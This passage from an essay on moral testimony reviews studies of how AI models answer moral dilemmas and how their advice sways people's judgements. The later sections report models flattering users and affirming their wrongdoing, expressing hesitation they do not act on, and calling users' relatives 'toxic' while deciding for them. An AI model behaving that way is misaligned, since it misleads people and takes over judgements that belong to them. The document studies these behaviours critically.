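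The claim about what trust can't provide is convincing, because a bare verdict about her father wouldn't help the daughter decide what to do if her mother-in-law fell ill next year. The claim about why understanding matters is also plausible, since she may have to explain herself to her father. Hills connects understanding with virtue. In a phrase quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the virtuous person is "her own moral compass" rather than someone who merely has access to one.

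Paulina Sliwa disputes Hills's definition in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't account for how much people learn from first-hand experience. A woman who has nursed her own father may see at once what the daughter should do but be unable to say why. She seems to lack understanding by Hills's test, although many people would ask her for advice before asking a philosopher.

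The weakest step in the argument is the inference that relying on moral testimony is bad. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is valuable and that testimony doesn't provide it. But relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and ignoring a reliable adviser won't make anyone understand more. If the daughter can't work out the answer herself, refusing to listen can leave her still without understanding and more likely to do the wrong thing.

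Other defenders think that deferring can be the right thing to do. Karen Jones (1999) described Peter, who lives in a cooperative and isn't good at noticing sexism. When the women in the house object to an applicant as sexist, he should trust them, even if he can't see what they see. David Enoch (2014) argued that deferring can reduce the risk to other people. Suppose that the daughter would choose wrongly 40% of the time if she followed her own judgement, but only 15% of the time if she followed her adviser's. Her father bears much of that risk, and on Enoch's view, her wish to judge for herself is a poor reason to expose him to more of it.

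Enoch's argument is strong if the daughter can tell who the better judge is, and this is harder in ethics than in medicine. Others can count how many of a surgeon's patients survive. No trial has measured how often advisers' moral verdicts are right, and for the same reason nobody can look up one adviser's record. The adviser's confidence alone should count for little, but the daughter may have indirect evidence, for example that he has helped many families and gains nothing from the choice, while she hasn't slept properly for weeks.

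### What a confident adviser should do

If Hills is right, an adviser who is sure that the father should move shouldn't just tell the daughter to move him. Her objection doesn't depend on the chance that the adviser is mistaken, so it applies even if he is right. He should give the daughter his reasons, including how much weight he gave the promise, and find out whether she can follow them. He can still state his conclusion. Hills allows people to take moral advice if they think it through for themselves, and knowing the answer can make the reasons easier to find, as it does for a student who checks the back of a mathematics textbook.

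If the defenders of deference are right, he may give the verdict alone when the daughter has good grounds to trust him. But his reasons are among the best evidence she can get about whether to trust him. If he never mentions the promise, or thinks it was only about a building, she learns that his judgement is worse than she thought. So in most cases both sides of this dispute would advise him to give his reasons along with the verdict. ASBH similarly requires a consultant who finds only one justifiable option to explain what is wrong with the others.

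Hills and the defenders differ when giving reasons would do little good at the time. Suppose the nursing home will hold a room only until morning, and the daughter tells her adviser that she is too tired to think and will do whatever he says. On Hills's view, he still has a reason to make her go through the arguments. If she lost the room as a result, her father would suffer too. The defenders have the better case here, because the adviser can tell her to take the room and explain his reasons the next day, before she has to face her father.

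## How AI systems answer hard moral questions

The daughter could put her question to an AI system instead of a person. Researchers who test how language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer such questions have to decide what to reward, and their decision usually favours one of the two views. Some fix a person's values and mark the model's verdict right or wrong. Others mark the reasoning and leave the conclusion open. Early work mostly concerned verdicts. Delphi, a system from 2021, learned to give them from 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgements, as Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) recount in *Incoherent by Design?*

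### Marking the verdict

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" whose values bear on the case, for a total of 3,795 descriptions. The model is asked to judge whether Character A would find a proposed action acceptable, and can answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous".

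Suppose Character A is the daughter, and she has decided that her father's safety matters more than her promise. The correct answer to whether she would find it acceptable to move him is then "Yes", whatever anyone else thinks of her priorities. The question tests the central claim of the single-verdict view, that the answer follows once her values are fixed. If she values both equally, Lee and colleagues count "Ambiguous" as correct.

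They tested ten models, and these three show the pattern:

| Model | Character sees both sides but puts one first | Character holds both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 93.91% correct | 49.28% correct |
| GPT-4o | 92.73% | 38.37% |
| Mistral 123B | 84.78% | 63.19% |

Mistral scored highest on the equal cases, in which the character takes neither side, with 63.19%. Guessing would give about 33%. Claude Sonnet got about half of these cases wrong by answering "Yes" or "No", the only possible wrong answers.

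Models also had trouble with characters whose values were challenged. When a character kept her beliefs despite the challenge, Claude Haiku correctly identified what she had thought beforehand 89.13% of the time, but what she thought afterwards only 31.88% of the time. Claude Sonnet did better, at 91.16% and 76.52%. If a daughter told one of these models that her brother had argued for a nursing home but she still put her promise first, the model might advise her as if he had persuaded her.

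The way the equal cases were marked is questionable. On the single-verdict view, a tie makes either option permissible, so a daughter who gives equal weight to her promise and her father's safety is allowed to move him. A model that answered "Yes" could be reasoning correctly and still be marked wrong. Lee and colleagues treat the acceptability of the act as indeterminate, which is closer to Broome's view that it can be vague which option is better. The low scores therefore show that these models seldom left a question open, but some of their answers may have been defensible. The models are also old, since GPT-4o came out in 2024.

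### Marking the reasoning

In October 2025, Chiu and colleagues released *MoReBench*, a test of how models reason about moral conflicts in 1,000 scenarios. In 58.6% of them, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked them an unappealing meal as a gesture of care. In the rest, the model itself has to act, for example as a research system that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

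The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. The experts wrote between 20 and 49 criteria for each scenario, and another expert reviewed each list. The 23,018 criteria fall under five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the model has to do | Share of criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Pick out the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.58% | 52.7% |
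| Clear process | Set out well-supported reasoning step by step | 13.08% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Justify how the considerations bear on each other | 24.21% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarify the available actions and what they imply | 16.11% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 7.87% | 81.1% |

Each criterion also has a weight. Good features get +1 to +3 according to their importance, and bad features get −1 to −3. A response with all the good features and none of the bad ones scores 100, and one with all the bad features and none of the good ones scores 0.

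For example, an invented rubric for the daughter's case might give +3 for mentioning the promise, +2 for mentioning her health, +3 for explaining how the promise relates to her father's safety, and −3 for advising her to deceive him. Suppose a model mentions the promise and her health, but doesn't connect the promise with safety or suggest deception. If it earns the weight of each good feature it includes and each bad feature it avoids, it gets 8 of 11 points, or about 73 out of 100.

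Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, in the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Their main results concern the models' thinking traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Another AI model decided which criteria each trace satisfied. Compared with human experts' decisions, it scored 76 out of 100 for accuracy in its worst category, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

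The gap between avoiding harm and integrating values is too large to dismiss in this way. The models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 47.9% of those for integrating values. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, but its figures for the individual models average to the higher ones.) Chiu and colleagues think the gap reflects how much effort developers have put into preventing harm. Avoiding harm is also the easier task. A model can avoid harmful advice by writing very little, but it has to do some moral reasoning to explain how a promise bears on someone's safety.

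| Model | Identifying | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 61.2% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% | 57.4% | 56.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 51.5% | 67.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% | 79.7% |

This ranking should be read with caution because outsiders generally see only a summary of the reasoning trace for models such as GPT-5, while open models such as Qwen3 show all of it. A summary can leave out considerations the model took into account. Longer traces also have more chances to satisfy a criterion, which may be why the smaller models in several families rank above the larger ones.

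Claude Opus 4.1 scored low for helpfulness for a more specific reason. Chiu and colleagues looked at traces from the two Claude models and found that the models often analysed the considerations from a distance, then recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. A daughter who got such an answer would learn only that her decision is complicated.

These scores correlated only weakly with results on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference (between −0.245 and 0.216), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

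A model's thinking trace shows whether it notices a trade-off, but the model may not tell the user about it. Chiu and colleagues found only weak evidence that models with better traces also give better final responses. The correlation was 0.47 after they corrected for length, just short of statistical significance, and 0.21 without the correction.

### What a rubric assumes

A scheme like this may seem to assume the trade-offs-first view. The criteria for identifying considerations and relating them to each other make up almost 63% of the total, so a model that answered only "Move him" would fail most of them even if moving him were right. Someone who believes in one correct answer could object that we should judge a model by its answers, as we do a calculator, and not penalize brevity.

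The objection is weaker when researchers score thinking traces, because these criteria then require only that the model notice the conflict, which Ross required of anyone facing one. A consequentialist like Sidgwick could also earn most of the marks by considering the promise carefully in private and then leaving it out of the advice. If researchers apply the same rubric to final responses, they assume that a good adviser tells people about the conflict, and not everyone accepts that.

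Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics favoured particular conclusions. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote essays of low, medium and high quality defending a randomly assigned conclusion. Another group wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusion. The high-quality essays averaged 0.53 for the assigned conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

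The rubrics don't seem to favor either conclusion, though 30 cases may be too few to reveal a small bias. Equal marks don't show that both conclusions are equally correct, since a good barrister can argue well for either side of a case that has a right answer. If there is a correct verdict about the father, a rubric that marks both conclusions equally doesn't measure whether the model found it. Chiu and colleagues accept this limitation because they think moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. Someone who disagrees can still use the scores as evidence about reasoning, since an adviser who overlooks half of the considerations is unlikely to be right except by luck.

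Rubrics have a different weakness, which is a problem for both views. They reward a model for listing considerations that experts have already judged relevant. If McDowell is right that some considerations are silenced, the value of the father's house may deserve no weight against his wishes, yet a model could gain marks for weighing it if an expert had put it on the list.

Most research has focused on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. Only 10 (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match a particular answer.

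Snoswell and colleagues also looked for tests of moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which facts of a case matter morally. Some form of this testing appeared in 23 papers (33%), but almost every paper used scenarios that already highlighted the important facts. A real user might mention the promise once, in the middle of a long message about care fees. Only three papers (4%) tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. The adviser used this ability when he asked the daughter what she had meant by her promise, but most of the published tests don't measure it.

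### Firm answers to contested cases

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They took their cases from earlier experiments with people. One set contained 14 comparisons between patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. Each model answered the whole set 60 times and departed from its usual choice only 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time.

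It isn't obvious that a model's answers should vary more. People choose differently partly because they have different values, and each person may feel quite sure of their choice. Asking one model the same question 60 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 60 people. Most of us would worry about a doctor whose answer changed from day to day. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many people may consult the same system, so its uniform answers could hide a disagreement that a group of human advisers would reveal.

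Another experiment tested hesitation more directly by adding the option of flipping a coin. People chose it across most of the comparisons, while models chose it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but they still rarely chose the undecided option.

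Whether this was a mistake depends on the patients. If they have equal claims, a lottery is arguably the fairest way to choose between them, and a model that always picks the younger one settles the tie by an undefended rule. If one patient has the stronger claim, flipping a coin gives the other an undeserved chance. People may also flip coins to avoid feeling responsible. The experiment shows that models are more decisive than people, which isn't yet evidence that they judge worse.

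The way AI models resolve conflicts is more worrying. In a third experiment, 289 people and several models compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally gave priority to the young, but they might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, so these models were in effect using a strict ranking of the traits.

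Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. When the coin was available, the most successful model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 45.23% of people's choices to 65.83%. The models also started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

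A model can also report hesitation that doesn't affect its decision. In *Crocodile Tears*, a working paper from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested models with a method that Hanselmann and Tanner had developed for people. They ran 60 trials in April 2025, 15 each with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one tragic trade-off, the model plays a chief executive who can afford to improve only one of workers' safety and environmental protection. Other trials used taboo trade-offs or routine ones, in which both values are ordinary.

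| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | Chose option 1 | Chose neither | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The models rated the tragic trade-offs about twice as difficult as the taboo ones, yet they chose the same option in 52 of the 60 trials. Hubbard and colleagues report that people in earlier studies split roughly equally in such cases. They conclude that the models express concern for both values while almost always favouring one, and they warn that users may trust a system because it seems to struggle. Tetlock's experiment gives some reason for that worry, since observers were less angry with the hospital manager when he took a long time over a tragic choice.

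The charge of "crocodile tears" goes too far, because someone can find a decision terrible and still make it the same way every time, like the soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die. Someone can also choose consistently without being certain. The models answered on a sliding scale, with lower numbers favouring option 1. They averaged 2.65 for the tragic trade-offs and 1.48 for the taboo ones, so they favoured option 1 in both, but less strongly in the tragic ones.

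The order of the options may also have mattered. In the routine trade-offs, where neither option had an obvious moral advantage, the models that made a choice picked the first option 26 times and the second 3 times. Some of the agreement on the tragic cases could therefore come from a habit of picking the first option. Even so, someone who asked one of these models about workers' safety and pollution would probably have got the same answer as anyone else who asked, with little sign that people disagree about it.

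### The values that models mention

An adviser who recommends the same option to everyone can still tell each person what that option sacrifices, but he can mention only the values that occur to him. Models seem to draw on fewer values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One user asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The paper compares the judgements and reasons people gave on the forum with those of ten models.

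Researchers sorted the reasons that models and people gave under 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists, but models relied on them more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The models' verdicts were also furthest from people's where people disagreed most. Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found an act acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. For GPT models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average and by about 34 points in the most divided cases. People have more reason to seek advice on those cases than on easy ones.

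Part of the gap in values is to be expected, because dozens of strangers with different histories will mention more things between them than one careful adviser would. Of the 60 values, the daughter needs only those that bear on her choice, including any she has overlooked. A model that relies on autonomy will probably bring up her father's say over where he lives. But people mentioned "communication" relatively more often than models did, and asking him what he fears about a nursing home may be the most useful thing she could do.

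Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by instructing models with sets of values drawn from those people use when discussing similar topics. The match with human judgements improved by 64.3%, and the variety of values rose by 13.1%. This suggests the models could use the missing values but didn't unprompted. However, matching a Reddit forum more closely doesn't necessarily mean giving good advice, and the method could just as easily reproduce the forum's prejudices.

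### Whether models keep the same priorities

If the daughter asks a model a question and later rewords it, she should get compatible answers unless the facts have changed. Nokhiz and colleagues tested this by asking models to reason within deontology (an ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism or virtue ethics, one at a time. For each scenario, they worded the question in three slightly different ways. They then translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions.

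The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and the tradition. A model violates deontic consistency when it labels an act obligatory in one answer and forbidden in another. Some philosophers reject that principle, but they have a theory on which both claims could be true, and the model does not.

However, the 78% figure is the worst result, and it comes from three fairly small open models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-20B. A slight change of framing may also bring in a morally relevant fact. If only one version stresses that a lie would protect someone, different answers needn't contradict each other. AI systems also did part of the translation into logic, which could have introduced more errors. The results are a good reason for users of small models to ask twice, but they are weak evidence about larger models.

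*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports a different kind of inconsistency. Six models received 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the wrongdoer from a stranger to a relative of the witness. Some prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, some whether people do report it, and some whether the model would. The models nearly always answered that reporting was right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the wrongdoer was close to them, but the models' answers about what they would do themselves followed their answers about what was right.

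A person can consistently believe that people protect their relatives and that they ought not to, though the researchers treat this as a gap between the models' social understanding and their choices. We usually admire someone who does what she thinks is right when she expects others not to.

A better criticism is that the models may generally use loyalty to explain behaviour but seldom to justify it. When o3-mini considered a burglary by someone's best friend, it explained people's silence mainly by loyalty. When asked what was right, its answer was that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, and it used no words that the researchers classed as expressing loyalty. That may be the correct verdict about burglary, but a model that generally reasons this way could wrongly treat the daughter's promise as a feeling she needs help to overcome.

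### Finding a third option

Some conflicts become easier when someone thinks of another option, such as the supported flat near the daughter. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. They added to each dilemma a compromise, which keeps something important from both sides, and a reframed option, which changes the terms of the conflict, for example by involving someone the original options left out.

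Both people and models often preferred the additions, especially the compromises. Models were much more attracted to the ones that GPT-5 had written:

| Who chose | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People wrote the options for some dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for others, so differences between the dilemmas may explain part of the result. But people's choices hardly changed between the two groups, so it is plausible that models tend to favor similar options. If so, a second model's approval would be poor evidence that the first model's suggestion is good.

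The researchers also compared options that people and models had written for the same dilemmas. Evaluators saw them in pairs, and the figures show how often each source won:

| Source | Compromise, overall | Reframed option, overall | Reframed option, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

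This is the strongest result in the models' favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 are also newer than the models in the other studies, although both came out before mid-2026. The human writers were graduate students or graduates working within an experiment's time and format limits, and a social worker with twenty years' experience might have done better. GPT-5's reframed options won most often overall, but they were hardly more feasible than people's, and nobody tried to carry out any of the options.

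The daughter mostly needs to know which options are feasible. A model may suggest a supported flat without information on whether there is one nearby, what it costs or whether it accepts people with failing memories. She can check those facts, and an idea she hadn't considered may be worth an afternoon of phone calls.

Choosing a third option can also mean giving something up without anyone saying so. When Choi and colleagues added the new options to the film-based dilemmas, the share of choices favouring freedom fell by less than one percentage point for people, but by 4.4 to 7.5 points for the seven models they analysed in this way. Similarly, the flat would protect the father and spare his daughter's health, but he would still have to leave his house. If a model offered the flat as the solution, she would have to find out from him how much that mattered.

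## How AI advice changes people's moral judgements

An AI system could give the daughter only a verdict, a verdict with reasons, or a statement of what would be lost with each option. Which is best for her depends partly on how each would affect her own judgement.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed people one of these answers along with a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can save the five by pushing a large stranger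 into the trolley's path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a moral adviser.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who could afterwards identify both their adviser and the advice. In both versions, these people were more willing to accept the sacrifice if the advice favoured it, whoever they thought had given it. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice. If people could discount the advice, those given opposite recommendations would have reported similar judgements when asked what they would have decided without it. Their answers still differed according to the advice, so the researchers concluded that people underestimate its influence.

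The people who remembered the advice may also have taken it most seriously, so its effect on everyone could be smaller. But chance can't explain a difference this large, and half of it is troubling on any view of the dilemma. If there is one correct answer, advice for both sides must have pushed some people away from it.

One possible explanation was that ChatGPT's arguments had convinced people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in May 2023, using only the bridge version, and reported the results in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They took one of the original answers for the sacrifice and one against it, and for some participants they deleted every sentence arguing for the recommendation. The analysis covered 1,269 people who passed the same kind of check. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger, with the 2023 results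 for comparison.

| Adviser | Advice | Told to push | Told not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With an argument (2023 study) | 63% | 25% |
| ChatGPT | With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | With an argument (2023 study) | 72% | 17% |
| Moral adviser | With an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | Verdict only | 78% | 19% |

*Justification optional* found that removing the argument from ChatGPT's advice made no significant difference to people's moral judgements. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the advice 3.95 for plausibility with an argument and 3.29 without one, but they followed both about equally. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is distressing and any advice offers an easy way out of it.

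So an adviser doesn't protect the daughter's judgement just by giving reasons for "Move him." She may find the advice more plausible without being any more likely to catch a mistake in it. The reasons could still be worth having, because the experiment measured people's conclusions, not the understanding that Hills thinks reasons provide.

### Advice about promises and parked cars

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, a man has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

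In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a fictitious philosopher. Selfish advice made people's answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but didn't follow his advice any more closely.

Another 490 people first put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or nonsense. The nonsense version told one person who asked about lazy teammates that the group should try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower, but when it later gave them ordinary advice about the laptop or a used car, they changed their answers as much as people who had used the sensible version.

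That result is a problem for Enoch's defence of deference, which works only if people defer to advisers who are better judges than they are. These participants had just seen good evidence that their adviser was a poor judge, but this made no detectable difference to how they responded to its next recommendation.

The last study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. It gave good reasons, no reasons beyond a restatement of the facts, or absurd ones, such as a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" that a higher price would make the seller a legend. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when AdviceAI gave no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd.

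Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it. On this account, reasons protect people a little, because they can show that a verdict rests on nonsense. But if a system can write a sensible-sounding paragraph for either side, its reasons will rarely reveal such a problem. If the daughter reads that her father "will adapt quickly with professional support", she can't tell from the sentence that the system has no information about him.

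### Trust and influence

In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants tended to shift their judgements towards an AI system's advice, even though they generally trusted human advisers more. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did, though it didn't influence every kind of decision. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more open to influence from both ChatGPT and the expert. The daughter may be especially open to it, since she is lying awake over a choice she can't easily undo.

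In 2023, Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared ethical advice from ChatGPT with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, participants who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, and experienced professionals couldn't say that either source was more useful. In a further study, people who at first resisted taking ethical advice from a chatbot became more accepting after they saw the quality of its reasoning.

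Appiah attributed the result to the system's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he is right, the preference is weak evidence that the advice was better. Readers of an advice column usually judge answers to other people's problems, and they tend to like answers close to what most of them already think. Such an answer may suit a daughter with unusual values much less well.

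### Choosing between values and verdicts

People who ask for advice may want an adviser to agree with their decision, to share their values, or both. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas adapted from MoReBench. In each dilemma, two values favoured different options, and the researchers treated the option favoured by a participant's higher-scoring value as the one that fit her values.

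Each participant saw replies from three AI advisers side by side and chose the one she would want to ask about a similar decision. In one dilemma, someone must either go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. The table below shows the kind of replies seen by a participant who cared more about the people close to her than about achievement. The last column gives participants' choices across all eight dilemmas.

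| The adviser shares her | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya includes not overextending yourself, so that the friendship lasts | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option. It was 8.3 percentage points more popular (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7) than the adviser that shared both the participant's values and decision, and 10.1 points more popular (3.9 to 16.2) than the one that shared only the decision.

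Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative as long as it appeals to something they care about. An adviser that makes such appeals might tell a daughter who puts loyalty first that she should move her father, because loyalty includes not leaving him where he will fall. That is a useful point, and she might not have thought of it.

The result is less striking than it sounds. Random choices would have given each adviser 33%. The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant's values favoured, rather than asking what they would do. Participants who score high on caring for others may still think that Maya would forgive them for missing the party, in which case the supposedly opposing adviser agreed with them. The study also didn't measure how well people judged with the help of the adviser they chose.

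Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. For six tasks, such as responding to an apology, giving money to charity or screening job candidates, they said whether they would consult an adviser and whether they would let one act for them. They refused every adviser in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. They also refused in 27% of the choices about having an adviser draft a reply to a friend, which they could edit before sending. Those choices involved different situations, so only the first two figures are directly comparable.

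The preference for the opposing adviser disappeared in these tasks, and participants did not reliably prefer any one adviser. They may want more agreement from a system that acts for them, or they may have found it hard to predict what each adviser would do.

People with stronger priorities among their values also refused more often. The third of the sample with the strongest priorities refused in 41% of their choices about drafting, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. This result was exploratory, but it makes sense. A woman who has already decided how much her promise counts needs an adviser less than one who hasn't, and she has more to lose if the adviser writes to her brother in words she wouldn't have chosen.

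### Flattering advice

Park's participants liked an adviser that recommended against their apparent preference. Other research suggests that people like to hear they are right, at least about something they have already done. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

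Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already described two experiments in a preprint with the same title. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where voters on a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either affirmed what the user had done or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. The table shows the difference flattery made on scales from 1 to 7.

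| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | 2.04 higher (62%) | 1.04 higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 lower (28%) | 0.49 lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The smaller effects in the live conversations are probably the better guide, because those people knew the other side of the story. Neither experiment included a group that received no advice, so the unflattering replies may have caused part of the difference by making people more self-critical. A forum's majority can also be wrong about who behaved badly.

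The researchers noticed that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that flattery works partly by leaving out one side of the conflict. Suppose the daughter moves her father without telling him first and then asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. A reply that praises her for looking after herself may be right about the move but still make her less likely to apologise for not telling him. An adviser who named what her father lost could agree with her decision and still give her a reason to make amends.

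These findings don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose participants were considering decisions that nobody had yet made. All three advisers in that study gave confident recommendations without judging anyone's conduct, and people who resent having their behaviour challenged can still welcome challenges to their plans.

### Handing over value judgements

Experiments last a few minutes, and participants know that researchers are watching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that summarises them without showing researchers the text. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, and for those in which users handed value judgements to Claude or let it make decisions or take actions that should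 have expressed their own values.

Severe cases of users handing over value judgements were rarer than severe cases of potential distortion of a user's view of reality, the most common kind, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do, without helping them work out what they valued. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

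Most of these figures are for potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. They see deference as a problem only when it leaves someone with judgements that aren't true to her own values, and they think each person has to discover those values for herself.

That assumption is close to the Emanuels' interpretive model, and people who prefer their deliberative model will reject it. But both sides can condemn the case Sharma and colleagues describe, in which an AI system "unconsciously" pressures a person into a new view, because she never gets the chance to weigh the argument. The trolley experiments suggest that people can change their view without weighing the argument even when nobody pressures them. Participants adopted an adviser's view, and most then reported that they had held it all along.

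Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. Together with the higher ratings for flattering replies, this is a good reason not to judge moral advice by how much people like it. A company that trains its models on such ratings may end up rewarding them for making people's decisions for them.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a verdict with a neutral statement of the trade-off. Landes and colleagues came closest, but they presented their neutral account of the laptop sale after a recommendation. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots should ideally give arguments on both sides instead of a verdict, but didn't test whether this would improve people's judgements. The trials of decision aids compared balanced information with usual care, not with a verdict.

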